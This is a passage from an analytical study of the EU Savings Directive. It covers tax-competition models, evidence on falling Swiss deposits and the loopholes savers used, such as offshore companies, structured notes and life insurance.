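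If savers pay a tax of *τ* at home and *t* in a foreign country, the amount of their savings that country attracts is proportional to *τ − t*. Its revenue from them is therefore proportional to *t*(*τ − t*), which is highest when *t* is half of *τ*. If the tax at home is €40, the foreign country collects the most by charging them €20, because a higher tax would drive away too many savers and a lower one would collect too little from each.

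If the country has to hand over 75% of this revenue, as the EU required, it keeps a quarter of *t*(*τ − t*). This is still highest at €20, so its tax rate does not change. The transfer moves money from the small country to the large one without changing the total.

With reporting, the home tax office learns enough to collect the rest of the tax from a proportion *p* of savers. In the model, the reporting country can still charge foreigners its own tax, which Article 16 of the directive also allowed. Fewer people save abroad because they may be caught. The two countries together always collect more than under withholding if the home country keeps at least some of the extra tax, but the small country may collect less.

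The table applies the model's formulas to a small country of 10 people and a large one of 100. The tax on one person's savings at home is 1, and the cost of saving abroad also reaches 1 for those who live farthest from the border. These numbers are only illustrative.

| Arrangement | Small country's revenue | Large country's revenue | Total | Large country's savings held in the small one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
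| Withholding, no transfer | 30.0 | 52.5 | 82.5 | 50 |
| Withholding, 75% transferred | 13.1 | 69.4 | 82.5 | 50 |
| Reporting, half of savers caught | 20.6 | 82.5 | 103.1 | 25 |
| Reporting, nine in ten caught | 12.2 | 97.5 | 109.7 | 5 |

If the small country could keep all the withholding tax, it would never choose to report. Once it has to transfer 75% of the tax, it would rather report if reports catch only half the savers, but not if they catch nine in ten. For a country with hardly any savers of its own, the break-even point is three-quarters, because it loses 75% of its revenue from foreigners under the EU's split and, under reporting, a share equal to the proportion of savers caught. The transfer therefore made reporting more attractive relative to withholding, but less so the better the reports worked.

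In this model, a country with less than a third of its neighbour's population always prefers withholding to reporting if neither system involves a transfer. Luxembourg had less than a hundredth of Germany's population, and Austria and Belgium had roughly a tenth each. But size cannot be the whole explanation, because Denmark, Finland and Ireland were smaller than Austria and agreed to report, as did Anguilla and Montserrat.

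Large countries could also have tried to pay for information. Keen and Ligthart considered having the home country give the reporting country part of the extra tax that the reports bring in. The payment makes foreign savers more valuable to the reporting country, which then lowers its own tax to attract more of them, and total revenue falls. But if the reporting country is not too small, the payment can still leave both countries better off than withholding would. The directive gave reporting states no share of the tax their reports produced, although it let withholding states keep a quarter of the tax they collected.

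The results change if a country has to tax residents and foreigners at the same rate, as Keen and Ligthart assumed in *Revenue Sharing and Information Exchange under Non-Discriminatory Taxation* (2005). Sharing the withholding tax then raises both countries' rates. The large country has less reason to keep its tax low, since it gets back part of what its residents pay abroad, and the small country can raise its own tax without losing its advantage. But under their formulas, a 75% transfer still leaves the small country worse off than no transfer if it has less than a tenth of its neighbour's population. They also found that both countries prefer reporting to withholding when neither system involves a transfer. Reporting is not necessarily ideal in this version of the model, however, because a withholding tax whose entire revenue goes to the home country does better still.

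Both models let governments choose the tax on foreigners, whereas the directive fixed the withholding rates. Probably more seriously, they also leave out the profits banks make from foreign customers. In the example above, reporting that catches nine savers in ten reduces foreign savings in the small country from 50 to 5, and the banks would lose that business whatever happened to tax revenue.

Huizinga and Nielsen (2003), in *Withholding taxes or information exchange*, modelled two governments that deal with each other repeatedly and asked how high a tax on interest earned abroad each system could sustain. The answer depended partly on how important bank profits were and how costly it was for governments to raise money in other ways. They also found that one country might withhold while the other reported, the kind of mixed arrangement the EU adopted.

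The revenue figures support the view that banking mattered more than the tax. The quarter of the withholding tax that Luxembourg kept for 2007 came to €51 million, or a little over €100 per inhabitant. That seems too small a sum to explain why its government resisted reporting for years. It had much more to lose if foreign customers took their money elsewhere.

### Whether withholding was a reasonable compromise

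The directive's preamble justified the exception by "structural differences" that prevented the three states from reporting at the same time as the others. It argued that a withholding tax could ensure a minimum level of effective taxation in the meantime, especially as the rate rose. The argument has some merit. The realistic alternative in 2003 was a veto, which would have left Germany with neither names nor money from Luxembourg. The tax brought savers' home governments more than €600 million for 2007, without requiring them to match any records to taxpayers. Given how many reports lacked a tax number or went unused, a guaranteed €450 could be worth more to Germany than a report that might lead to €1,600.

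The tax was also fairly cheap to run. Deloitte estimated that the directive cost Luxembourg's paying agents about €35 million a year, though this estimate is as rough as its figure for the reporting states. That is about a sixth of the €204 million that Luxembourg's withholding tax must have raised in 2007, before the revenue was split.

The case against the withholding tax is that it gave bank secrecy a recognised place in EU law and let savers keep their accounts secret by paying less than the tax they owed. During the first three years, a German with a 40% tax rate could keep an account hidden for little more than a third of the tax she owed on the interest. Her government received its share of the money, but no information that would help it collect the rest or the tax on the capital. Bank deposits offer weak evidence that savers valued this secrecy. Hemmelgarn and Nicodème found that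 customers other than banks held about 35% of foreign deposits in the withholding countries and in countries outside the rules, compared with 20% in those that exchanged information. They thought this might reflect a preference for secrecy, but the figures include companies' deposits as well as individuals', and London and Frankfurt attract so much business between banks that the share held by other customers there would be low anyway.

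The rising rate answered only part of this objection, because it reduced the gain from hiding interest but did nothing about hidden capital. The rate reached 35% in July 2011, after Belgium had already switched to reporting. A German who still chose the anonymous deduction in Luxembourg then lost almost as much as she would have paid in tax at home, so avoiding tax on the interest was probably not her main reason for staying hidden.

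## Moving accounts to companies and to countries outside the rules

Both the report and the withholding tax applied only when a bank inside the system paid interest to an individual. A saver could escape both by making a company or trust the owner of her account, or by moving the account to a bank in a country that did not apply the rules. Either way, she could keep her money in an ordinary deposit.

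### A company or trust as the owner on paper

Suppose the woman in Trier bought a company in Panama and made it the owner of her Luxembourg account. Her bank would then pay the interest to a company, but the directive covered only interest that individuals received for their immediate benefit. The bank would have nobody to report and no tax to deduct, even though she still controlled the money. According to Johannesen, such companies were cheap and easy to get because offshore banks typically dealt directly with the firms that set them up.

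A trust could serve the same purpose. In a discretionary trust, the trustee decides which beneficiaries get money and when, so none of them has a right to the interest when the bank pays it.

The bank would often know who was behind the company, because anti-money-laundering rules required it to find out, but the directive did not generally require it to use that knowledge. When the European Commission asked member states about customers that were companies or similar arrangements, only nine referred to specific obligations to use such information.

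Governments had foreseen part of the problem. Article 4(2) of the directive made some entities, such as certain partnerships, paying agents as soon as they received interest on behalf of individuals. For example, if the woman in Trier belonged to a Dutch partnership with an account in Metz, the French bank would report the partnership's name, address and total interest to the French authorities, who would pass this on to the Netherlands. The partnership would then have to report her share to the Dutch authorities, who would send it to Germany. Austria, Belgium and Luxembourg could instead have their banks deduct the tax from the payment to the partnership.

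This provision did not cover the structures a tax evader was most likely to choose. It applied only to entities established in a member state, which excluded the company in Panama. Within the EU, it exempted almost all legal persons (including ordinary companies), entities taxed under the general rules for businesses, and investment funds authorised under EU law. There was some reason to exempt companies, since a French or German company normally pays tax on its own interest. But if a company is in a country that does not tax it and its owner does not declare the income, neither pays tax on the interest.

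The savings agreements left an even larger gap. The agreements with the ten dependent and associated territories had a similar provision on receiving entities, but the five with European non-member states had none. One of those five was with Switzerland, which supplied almost half the withholding tax.

Member states also disagreed about what Article 4(2) meant. The European Commission found that eleven counted an entity as taxed even if its tax rate was zero or close to it. In five, an entity that paid no tax itself was exempt if its owners were taxable on its profits, although its home state might be unable to tax owners who lived abroad. Only six gave any guidance on how an entity could prove it was exempt.

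Trusts caused similar confusion. When nobody yet knew which beneficiary would receive the interest, sixteen member states treated the trustee as the beneficial owner. Malta and the United Kingdom, which both have extensive trust law, did not confirm that they did so for trustees living abroad. The Commission concluded that such cases might have no beneficial owner to report.

Several governments supplied no figures on payments to entities under Article 4(2). Most of the paying agents that Deloitte surveyed said all their customers were individuals, and none of those that did serve such entities would have collected the information voluntarily. It is therefore impossible to say how much interest the provision caught, but it was probably very little.

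### A bank in a country that did not take part

The rules depended on where the bank was, so a German who held a French company's bonds at a bank in Singapore faced neither the report nor the tax. Singapore, Hong Kong, Dubai, Panama and Macao had not signed savings agreements, and Hemmelgarn and Nicodème say these were the places critics mentioned most often.

Some of these places held large sums for foreign customers. In 2004, banks in Singapore held $141 billion for foreign customers other than banks, compared with $331 billion in Switzerland and $165 billion in Luxembourg, according to figures in Johannesen. The United States, with $515 billion, also stayed outside the system.

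The tax Germany received on €4,000 of interest depended on what the woman in Trier did with her account. Germany received €450 if she kept it in Luxembourg and paid the 15% tax, nothing if she moved it to Singapore and still did not declare the interest, and €1,600 if she brought the money home and paid her 40% tax. A fall in deposits in Luxembourg or Switzerland could therefore mean that the directive was working or that it was failing.

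### The fall in Swiss deposits in 2005

The most detailed evidence comes from Johannesen's study of Swiss bank deposits. It uses quarterly data from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation of central banks, on how much the residents of one country hold in the banks of another. The data run from the end of 1995 to March 2008 and exclude deposits that belong to other banks. They include money that Swiss banks placed abroad as agents for their customers, which was subject to the new withholding tax.

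Total foreign deposits in Switzerland grew faster after July 2005 than before, but the total does not isolate the effect of the tax, which applied only to EU residents. Johannesen therefore compared the change in EU residents' deposits with the change in deposits held by residents of other countries, and attributed the difference to the tax. With this method, called difference-in-differences, anything that affected both groups equally, such as a change in Swiss interest rates, cancels out.

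With each group's average deposits at the end of 2004 set to 100, his simplest estimates put deposits from countries outside the EU at about 105 by the end of September 2005 and those from EU countries at about 71. EU deposits were therefore 32% lower than if they had followed the same path as the others.

The same calculation for other dates gives the following gaps.

| Date | EU-owned Swiss deposits compared with the path of non-EU deposits |
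|---|---|
| End of March 2005 | 3% lower |
| End of June 2005 | 18% lower |
| End of September 2005 | 32% lower |
| End of December 2005 | 34% lower |
| End of September 2006 | 42% lower |
| End of March 2008 | 34% lower |

The gap in March 2005 was too small to distinguish from chance. Most of the fall came in the next two quarters, one before the tax began and one after. The method assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel without the tax. Nobody can prove this, but they had followed similar paths for almost ten years. If something else caused the fall, it must have affected the EU customers of Swiss banks, but not their other foreign customers, in the same six months.

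Johannesen then adjusted for differences between countries in income, trade, interest rates, exchange rates and taxes. His twelve main estimates of the fall range from 25% to 36%. When he separated the long-run effect from the quarters around the start of the tax, his estimates of the long-run fall were higher, at 30% to 39%. He summarises the fall as 30% to 40%, although several of his estimates are lower.

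He left residents of offshore centres out of the comparison. If a German put her Swiss account in the name of a Panamanian company, the BIS would count the money as Panamanian. Deposits in the comparison group would then rise because of the tax, and the estimated effect would be too large. He also left out the twelve countries that joined the EU between 2004 and 2007, because they made other agreements with Switzerland, on matters such as trade and the movement of capital, at almost the same time as the tax began. In an earlier version of the study, their deposits also fell around July 2005 but then recovered.

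Exchange rates could have distorted the figures too, because the BIS records deposits in dollars. A fall in the euro would reduce the recorded value of euro accounts even if nobody withdrew money. Johannesen therefore looked at each major currency separately. Deposits in euros, dollars and pounds fell by 26% to 39%, and those in Swiss francs fell by only 6% to 18%.

The European Commission's 2012 evaluation provides some further support. The agreement with Switzerland did not tax interest from Swiss sources, so it mainly affected deposits that Swiss banks had placed abroad for their customers. When the Commission looked at those deposits alone, it found an even stronger effect, as one would expect if the tax was the cause.

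For Luxembourg, Jersey, Guernsey and the Isle of Man together, Johannesen reports a fall of 15% to 30%. This result is less certain because two of his eight estimates were only 7% or 8% and could be due to chance. He suggests that households own a smaller share of deposits in these places, which have large investment fund industries.

### How strongly savers reacted to the tax

An *elasticity* measures how strongly one thing reacts to another. It is the percentage change in the first divided by the percentage change in the second. Before July 2005, a saver who hid a Swiss account kept all her interest. A 15% tax then cut the share she kept by 15%, to 85%. If this made deposits fall by 30%, the elasticity is 30 ÷ 15, or 2. If deposits fell by 37.5%, it would be 2.5.

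Johannesen estimates an elasticity of 2 to 2.5, meaning that deposits fell by 2% to 2.5% when hidden savers kept 1% less of their interest. A 40% fall, the top of his range for the drop in deposits, would imply an elasticity of about 2.7.

Tax evaders probably reacted more strongly than the BIS figures show, because the figures do not separate households from firms. Firms were exempt from the tax, and honest savers could avoid it by letting the bank report their interest, so neither group had a reason to move their money. If evaders owned half the deposits, they alone must have withdrawn 60% to 80% of their money to produce a total fall of 30% to 40%, which would put their elasticity at 4 to 5.

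The European Commission criticised an earlier version of the study for assuming that most of the deposits belonged to households. Swiss banking statistics suggested that private customers accounted for between 30% and 50% of the banks' business. The criticism is fair, but it does not explain the fall, because if firms owned many of the deposits and did not react, households must have reacted even more strongly.

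Two other effects could have biased the elasticity. Most EU countries began reporting at the same time as Switzerland began withholding, so some savers may have moved hidden money into Switzerland from countries such as France, which would have masked part of the outflow. Others may have left Switzerland because they knew the tax would rise to 20% and then 35%. If so, the elasticity attributes too much of the outflow to the initial 15% rate. Johannesen thought he had more likely underestimated the reaction than overestimated it.

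The figures cover only deposits, which is a more serious limitation. The tax also applied to interest on bonds that savers held through their banks, and the data do not show whether savers moved those bonds. The data also do not show whether savers who closed a deposit used the money to buy shares through the same Swiss bank. Some of the money missing from deposits may therefore never have left Switzerland.

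### Where the money went

Johannesen extended the comparison to banks in 30 countries and territories to see whether savers had moved their accounts to centres outside the rules. Macao and Panama were the only offshore centres among them that had not joined the system. The study could not test two of the most obvious destinations, because Singapore was not among the 30 and Hong Kong's figures did not show which countries its depositors came from.

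The results for Macao and Panama depend on the statistical method. One method uses logarithms, so it must drop every case in which a country's residents held no deposits. It shows increases of 16% to 38%, which could be due to chance. Another method keeps those cases and shows increases of 282% to 334%. The second method is more credible here because residents of several EU countries had no deposits in these centres before the directive and hundreds of millions of dollars there once it applied. An earlier version of the study, which Hemmelgarn and Nicodème cite, found no evidence that deposits moved to countries outside the rules.

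Even a fourfold increase would explain only a small part of the fall in Switzerland, because Macao and Panama had so little EU money to begin with. The method that keeps the zeros also shows an increase of 32% to 39% in ordinary banking countries outside the system, such as the United States and Canada, but the other method shows no clear change. Hemmelgarn and Nicodème warn that the BIS series for British deposits in the United States had large breaks in early 2003 and in the second quarter of 2006, which made deposits there appear to jump. The second break could account for some of the 32% to 39% increase.

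The evidence on companies is stronger. The BIS records only the immediate owner of a deposit, so Johannesen could not tell which Panamanian companies belonged to Europeans. Instead, he compared Panamanian-owned deposits in Switzerland with those in countries outside the rules. After July 2005, the deposits in Switzerland grew by 129% relative to the others. When he also used deposits from other offshore centres as a comparison, the increase was 95% to 98%, and it was 64% to 77% with the method that keeps the zeros. One would expect this if savers left their money in Switzerland and changed only the name on the account.

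He found no such increase for companies in the British Virgin Islands, even though these companies were just as popular with Swiss banks' customers and would have avoided the tax equally well. One possible explanation is that savers expected Panama to resist cooperating for longer, because the islands had signed savings agreements and Panama had not. Panama was also unusually secretive, as its authorities had no legal power to obtain information about a company's owners for a foreign government.

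The European Commission found a similar change in who owned deposits in Switzerland and Guernsey. Of the jurisdictions with savings agreements, only these two let it use their detailed figures. The Commission compared deposits from the EU with those from two groups of countries and territories where it thought owners might use companies or trusts to avoid the directive. Between 2004 and 2007, the EU's share of the combined total fell from 50% to 35%. The share of the group outside the savings agreements, which included Panama, Hong Kong and Singapore, rose from 24% to 34%. The group inside the agreements gained the rest. Some depositors in the two groups must have been genuine local businesses, but the Commission reasonably assumed that most were companies or trusts acting for people elsewhere.

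### Whether savers began to pay tax at home

Savers could also have responded by starting to declare their interest, for example by keeping the Swiss account and letting the bank report it. According to Swiss government figures, EU residents disclosed about 6% of their Swiss interest in 2005 and 11% in 2007. Many of them had probably already been declaring it, so the directive itself must have persuaded fewer savers than these figures suggest.

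Savers could also move the money to a bank at home, which usually reported interest to the tax office. Johannesen had no figures on this, so he tested for it indirectly. On €4,000 of interest, a saver now paid €600 in Switzerland, at 15%. Bringing the account home would cut the tax to €400 for a Greek, at 10%, but could raise it to as much as €1,880 for a Dane, at 47%. If people were bringing their money home, Swiss deposits should have fallen more for savers from countries with low taxes on interest. If they were moving it to Panama or into a company, the tax rate at home should have made no difference, because they would avoid that tax either way.

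He first estimated a fall of 40% for a country with a 10% tax rate and 33% for one with a 47% rate, a difference small enough to be due to chance. He also split countries at the median tax rate of 27%, and found a fall of 35% for those above it and 36% for those below. He concluded that repatriation explained little of the decline.

The test is weaker than this conclusion suggests. It used only 24 or 25 home countries, including those outside the EU, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. In all eight versions, deposits fell more for low-tax countries, as they would if some savers were bringing money home. With the method that keeps the zeros, deposits fell 40% at the lower tax rate and 24% at the higher one, although this difference was not statistically significant either. Tax rates may also be a poor guide to who would bring money home, because a saver with undeclared capital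 might fear an investigation even if the tax on her interest was low.

Still, the low rate of disclosure and the growth in Panamanian-owned deposits make it unlikely that most of the money returned. Johannesen also mentions a study he did with Gabriel Zucman on treaties that let tax authorities request information from offshore centres. They found that savers responded by moving deposits from one centre to another rather than bringing them home.

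### Why other studies found no clear effect

Hemmelgarn and Nicodème used the same BIS statistics and concluded that the directive had no measurable effect on international savings. They compared EU residents' deposits held in countries that withheld tax, countries that reported interest and countries outside the system. The withholding countries' share fell from 35.0% in mid-2003 to 29.3% in mid-2005, then stayed stable. Countries outside the system gained most of that share. Hemmelgarn and Nicodème did not attribute the shift to the directive because it came before the tax began, but they acknowledged that some savers might have moved their money early.

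The two studies' findings differ less than their conclusions suggest. Both found that EU residents' deposits in withholding countries declined relative to those elsewhere. In Johannesen's figures, the fall began only in the three months before July 2005, whereas Hemmelgarn and Nicodème saw a gradual shift over two years.

Their different designs explain much of the rest. Hemmelgarn and Nicodème looked only at deposits from within the EU, so they could not see that other foreigners were increasing their Swiss deposits while EU residents withdrew theirs. They also grouped Switzerland with countries such as Belgium and Austria, where fewer of the deposits may have belonged to tax evaders. Their group of outside countries consisted of Australia, Canada, India, Japan, Taiwan, Turkey and the United States. It did not include Panama, Macao or Singapore, so accounts moved there would have disappeared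 from their figures. Breaks in the data on British deposits in the United States also obscured changes in the outside countries' share.

They also tested whether the directive changed the total interest that households received. Their annual data ended in 2006, so it covered at most two years after the directive began. The total also included interest from domestic banks, so even a large movement out of Switzerland would have been hard to detect. The estimated effect changed from positive to negative when they measured a country's size by its economy instead of its population. The test therefore offers little evidence for or against an effect.

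In 2012 the European Commission repeated Johannesen's comparison of EU and non-EU deposits for nine countries. The results were mixed:

- In Switzerland, France and the United Kingdom, EU deposits grew more slowly than non-EU deposits after the directive began.
- In Germany, Luxembourg and the Netherlands, there was no clear pattern.
- In Austria, Belgium and Ireland, EU deposits grew faster.

When the Commission added all nine together, it again found slower growth in EU deposits.

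This does little to undermine the Swiss result. The Commission compared trends on graphs without adjusting for other differences between countries, and a change in the set of reporting banks had disrupted the Austrian series. There was also no reason to expect a large fall in most of these countries, because few people hid money in countries like Germany or the Netherlands. Johannesen himself found little change in the participating countries that were not offshore centres. The Luxembourg result is a bigger problem for his findings, because his estimates for the smaller centres included Luxembourg.

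Unlike the BIS figures, European Central Bank data separate households from companies, but they cover only banks in EU countries. Euro-area households reduced their fixed-term deposits in other euro-area countries by 39% between January 2003 and November 2005. The decline may not have been a response to the directive, since it began well before the tax, and deposits that savers could withdraw at any time did not fall in the same way. Part of the decline also came from France and Spain reclassifying many fixed-term deposits in mid-2005.

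In the same data, households' share of fixed-term deposits in Luxembourg fell while the share of non-financial companies rose. Savers may have transferred their accounts to companies, as they seem to have done in Switzerland, but the figures would look the same if ordinary businesses had deposited more.

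## Savings products that the definition of interest left out

A saver could also keep her account in her own name at the same Luxembourg bank and change what it held. The bank reported or taxed only interest, so she could avoid both by buying a product whose return the directive did not define as interest. This was simpler than setting up a company, but the new product had to be safe enough for someone who would otherwise have left her money on deposit.

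### What counted as interest

Hemmelgarn and Nicodème point out that Article 6 of the *European Directive on the Taxation of Savings* started from the definition of interest in the OECD's model tax treaty. Interest was income from debt claims of every kind (money owed to the saver), including deposits, government bonds and company bonds. It included prizes and premiums attached to bonds, but not penalties for late payment.

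The directive also counted interest that had built up but not yet been paid. Some bonds pay nothing until they mature. If the woman in Trier bought one for €820 and got back €1,000 five years later, the €180 was interest. If she sold the bond earlier, the interest that had built up by then counted, so she could not avoid the rules by selling just before a payment.

Funds needed a separate rule because the borrower owes the interest on a fund's bonds to the fund, not to the saver. According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the Council* (2008), ministers accepted in November 2000 that a purely formal definition of interest would not work and would distort competition between bonds held directly and bonds held through funds. When a fund paid out income, the part that came from interest counted as interest, normally regardless of the fund's other holdings. But many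 funds reinvest their income, and savers receive it only as a higher price when they sell. The gain on the sale counted only if the fund had more than 40% of its assets in debt, a threshold that fell to 25% on 1 January 2011.

Suppose the woman bought units in two funds for €20,000 each through her Luxembourg bank. Fund A held 45% bonds and Fund B held 35%, with the rest in shares. Neither fund paid out income, and she sold each holding for €23,000, a gain of €3,000. If €700 of Fund A's gain and €550 of Fund B's came from interest, the withholding tax would have been as follows.

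| | Fund A (45% debt) | Fund B (35% debt) |
|---|---|---|
| Sold in 2007, whole gain counted | €450 | €0 |
| Sold in 2007, only the gain from interest counted | €105 | €0 |
| Sold in late 2011, whole gain counted | €1,050 | €1,050 |

The second row reflects an option in Article 6 that let a member state count only the part of a gain that came from interest. Without that option, the directive taxed Fund A's profits on shares as if they were interest, while the interest earned inside Fund B went untaxed. If Fund B had paid out its €550 of interest as it came in, all of it would have counted.

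A state could also exclude its own funds altogether if they held no more than 15% of their assets in debt, and the other states had to accept that choice. The percentages depended on the investment policy in the fund's rules, or on its actual holdings if the rules did not set one out. A fund whose rules capped debt at 40% was therefore outside the definition until 2011, although it was a poor substitute for a deposit if the other 60% was in shares.

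A better substitute was a bond fund with the right legal form. The directive covered UCITS, the funds that managers can sell to the public throughout the EU under common rules. Among other EU funds, it covered those set up by contract but not those set up as companies, so two funds could hold identical bonds and only one would fall under the directive. The Commission said ministers had not intended this.

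There is little sign that savers exploited the gap. Funds other than UCITS held 22% of European fund assets in both 2002 and 2007, and 25% in 2010, according to industry figures published by the European Commission. In the countries that broke their figures down by type, funds reserved for institutions, which individuals could not buy, accounted for more than all of the growth after 2007.

The same figures show bond funds falling from 31% of UCITS assets in 2002 to 27% in 2004 and 22% in 2007, before recovering to 24% in 2010. The decline began well before the directive applied, and the amount in bond funds rose between 2002 and 2007. Their share fell because equity funds grew faster while stock prices were rising.

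### Older bonds and the test of their prices

Article 15 exempted *grandfathered bonds*, which were first issued before 1 March 2001 or had a prospectus that the authorities approved before then. For most of them, the exemption ran until the end of 2010 at the latest. If a government or a listed public body sold more of the same bond after February 2002, the whole issue fell under the rules. For other borrowers, only the new part did.

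The exemption was meant to avoid "market disruption", according to the directive's preamble. Many international bonds have a gross-up clause, which requires the borrower to make up for any tax deducted from the interest. If a bond pays €5 a year and a 15% tax applies, the borrower has to pay about €5.88 to leave the holder with €5. Such bonds usually also let the borrower repay early if this happens, which hurts investors who paid more than the bond's face value. A new withholding tax could have triggered both clauses in contracts written without the directive in mind. This is also why the exemption continued after 2010 only for bonds with both clauses, and only where the bank was in a withholding state.

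For a saver who already owned bonds, an exempt bond was an almost perfect substitute for a newer one from the same borrower. It was a weaker substitute for a deposit, because its price could fall before it matured. The supply of exempt bonds also shrank every year as old ones matured.

*Interest Income Tax Evasion, the EU Savings Directive, and Capital Market Effects* (Klautke and Weichenrieder, 2008) used the prices of these bonds to look for evasion. If tax evaders wanted exempt bonds, they should have bid up their prices, which would have lowered the return before tax. For example, an evader with a covered bond paying 4% kept 3.4% after the 15% withholding tax, so she should have been willing to buy an otherwise identical exempt bond that paid more than 3.4%. The tax could therefore have opened a gap of up to 0.6 percentage points between the two bonds' pre-tax returns, or 1.4 points at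 the later rate of 35%.

Hemmelgarn and Nicodème report that the study found no significant difference in returns. Its explanation was that savers had so many other ways to escape the directive that they did not need to pay extra for this one. On this reasoning, an evader would not give up more interest on an exempt bond than her cheapest alternative would cost. If she could use a Panamanian company to hold a bond that the directive covered, at a cost of 0.1% of her capital a year, she would not accept 3.4% on an exempt bond when the covered one paid 4%.

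This explanation is plausible, since Johannesen also describes such companies as cheap. But the same result could have come about in other ways.

The most important alternative is that evaders may have been too small a part of the market to affect prices. Most international bonds were held by institutions, which the directive did not cover. If evaders had pushed the return on an exempt bond down to 3.5% while a similar covered bond paid 4%, a pension fund could have earned half a percentage point more a year by switching to the covered bond. Such switching would have closed the gap. So evaders could have bought large amounts of exempt bonds without changing their relative price, as long as institutions still had some to sell.

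The difference may also have been too small to detect, so failing to find a significant one does not show that there was none. The 0.6 points is an upper limit, and bonds differ by similar amounts because some borrowers are riskier or some issues are harder to sell. For most bonds the exemption was due to end in 2010, so someone who bought a bond in July 2005 that matured in 2015 could count on the exemption for only about half the remaining time.

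Equal prices therefore do not show whether evaders used grandfathered bonds heavily or hardly at all. Data on who owned the bonds could show this.

### Structured notes

A structured note is a security whose return follows a formula, often based on share prices. Suppose the woman in Trier paid a bank €50,000 for a four-year note. The bank promised to return the €50,000 at the end and to add €8,000 if a share index had not fallen. A deposit at 4% would earn the same €8,000 over four years, without compounding. She might earn nothing, but if she held the note for the full term, she would lose capital only if the bank failed. The €8,000 could fall outside the definition of interest because it depended on the share index.

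According to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2008), ministers chose in May 1999 and again in November 2000 to leave out all such "innovative financial products", on condition that they would be reconsidered at the directive's first review. The Commission said that the directive in general was drafted narrowly to give banks simple and clear rules. That aim was understandable here, because the bank that pays the saver often doesn't know how another firm built the product.

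The European Commission first suggested judging products by their substance, whatever their legal form. Banks and other firms objected that they could not apply such a test in practice. A list of products would have been easier to use, but the Commission thought that updating it would take too long. The Commission later found that sixteen member states applied general doctrines of substance over form or abuse of law to the directive, but none had a list of products that might count as interest under those doctrines, so a bank had no easy way to tell which notes were affected.

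Sales of new products of this type rose by an average of more than 30% a year between 2000 and 2007, according to a commercial database that the European Commission used. Products that guaranteed at least the full capital made up 60% to 70% of sales. The share based on interest rates, and so closest to a deposit, grew from 3% in 2001 to almost 30% in 2007. The Commission's *Report from the Commission to the Council* (2012) put the total outstanding in the EU markets covered at €767.3 billion.

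These figures show that savers had plenty of substitutes, but not that they bought them to escape the directive. Much of the growth came before July 2005, and some of it may be an artefact of the database, which started only in 2001 and whose estimated 90% coverage applies from 2005. A 2007 industry study that the Commission cites gave low interest rates and investors' desire for capital protection as reasons for the growth, and found few cross-border sales. Some of the products were funds, which the directive could already cover if they held enough debt.

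The database does not separate domestic customers from foreign ones, so the Commission used the country where firms had made the products as a substitute. It counted 1,707 products from Luxembourg, sold mainly in Belgium and France, and 928 from Switzerland, of which 841 were for the German market. But the directive depended on where the saver's bank was, not where the product came from, so a German who bought a Swiss note through her branch in Trier was a domestic customer.

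Some evidence suggests that sellers saw the products as close substitutes. According to the Commission, the European fund industry's association told it in 2007 that if the directive covered more funds, it must also cover structured bonds and insurance policies that competed for the same customers. The association had an interest in burdening its competitors, but it would have had little reason to complain if savers did not compare these products.

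### Life insurance as a container for investments

The preamble limited the directive's scope to interest, which left out insurance and pension benefits. According to the 2008 report, member states taxed interest in much the same way. An insurance policy that pays a family €200,000 if a parent dies is also different in substance from interest.

However, some life insurance provides very little insurance. Under a *unit-linked* policy, the insurer invests the customer's premium in funds, and the policy is worth whatever the fund units are worth. The woman in Trier could put €100,000 into such a policy and have it invested in bonds. If she died when the investments were worth €100,000, her heirs might receive €101,000. While the policy ran, the interest went to the insurer. If she cashed it in before she died, she received an insurance benefit. Economically, she owned a bond fund, and if the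 policy let her withdraw money at short notice, she could use it almost like a savings account.

The clearest evidence that savers switched products comes from Andorra, which began to levy the withholding tax in July 2005. Life insurance premiums there rose from €61 million in 2004 to €1.8 billion in 2005. In a report quoted by the European Commission, the International Monetary Fund explained that the prospect of higher taxes had led EU customers of Andorran banks to look for alternatives, including policies from insurers those banks controlled.

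The 2005 premiums were large for Andorra. The country transferred €12.8 million of withholding tax to member states for 2006, according to Hemmelgarn and Nicodème, which implies about €114 million of taxed interest. If the accounts paid 3%, they held about €3.8 billion, so the 2005 premiums equalled almost half of what remained in taxed accounts a year later. Some of the policies may have belonged to Andorrans or to people who bought them for other reasons. Low interest rates had also been drawing customers away from deposits since 2000, but that gradual shift cannot easily explain a thirtyfold rise in one year.

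In the larger centres the timing is much less clear. The Commission published industry figures, in billions of euros, for premiums on life insurance that firms in eleven member states sold across borders.

| | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luxembourg | 5.0 | 7.1 | 8.9 | 10.8 | 9.8 |
| Ireland | 6.6 | 9.4 | 12.7 | 15.8 | 20.5 |
| All eleven | 30.2 | 38.3 | 42.9 | 48.3 | 52.4 |

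Luxembourg's sales doubled in four years, and unit-linked policies made up more than 80% of its life insurance premiums in 2005. But growth slowed from 43% in 2004, before the tax, to 26% and 21% in the next two years, and sales fell in 2007. Savers may have acted early, since ministers had agreed on the tax in January 2003. However, Irish sales grew just as fast in 2004 and faster afterwards, although Ireland had no withholding tax and far less of a reputation for hiding money. Something other than the directive must have driven at least part of the growth in both countries.

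The Commission also cited press reports that people were using insurance policies to hide undeclared money, but it found no study of how many savers had moved from deposits to insurance.

### Dividends and gains on shares

Dividends and profits on shares were the largest category left out, and the least like a deposit. In 2008 several governments asked to include them. The Commission answered that a withholding tax works only if the bank knows how much net income to tax. A bank usually knows how much interest it has paid, but often not what a customer paid for her shares. If she bought shares for €48,000 and sold them for €50,000, a 15% tax on the proceeds would take €7,500 from a gain of €2,000. The rules for taxing such gains also varied widely between countries.

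This argument does not apply to dividends, since a bank knows exactly what dividend it has credited. The Commission was concerned instead that the same income might be reported and subjected to withholding tax several times as it passed from one company to another. That is a good reason to leave out dividends paid to companies, but a weaker one for dividends paid to individuals.

Few people with money on deposit would have bought shares just to avoid the withholding tax. On a €100,000 account paying 4%, the 15% tax came to €600 a year, or 0.6% of the capital. By comparison, the value of EU households' shares fell by 29% in 2008, according to the Commission's figures. Savers who already held both shares and deposits abroad could more easily have moved money from deposits into shares.

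### Whether households changed their savings

If many savers had moved from interest-bearing products to shares, interest should have become a smaller part of household investment income. Hemmelgarn and Nicodème looked for this decline in the national accounts of 20 member states. The table gives percentages of households' income from savings and investments. Most of the rest was income credited to insurance policyholders.

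| | 2000 | 2002 | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest | 33.9 | 30.8 | 28.0 | 27.0 | 28.2 |
| Dividends | 42.6 | 45.1 | 48.2 | 48.9 | 47.8 |

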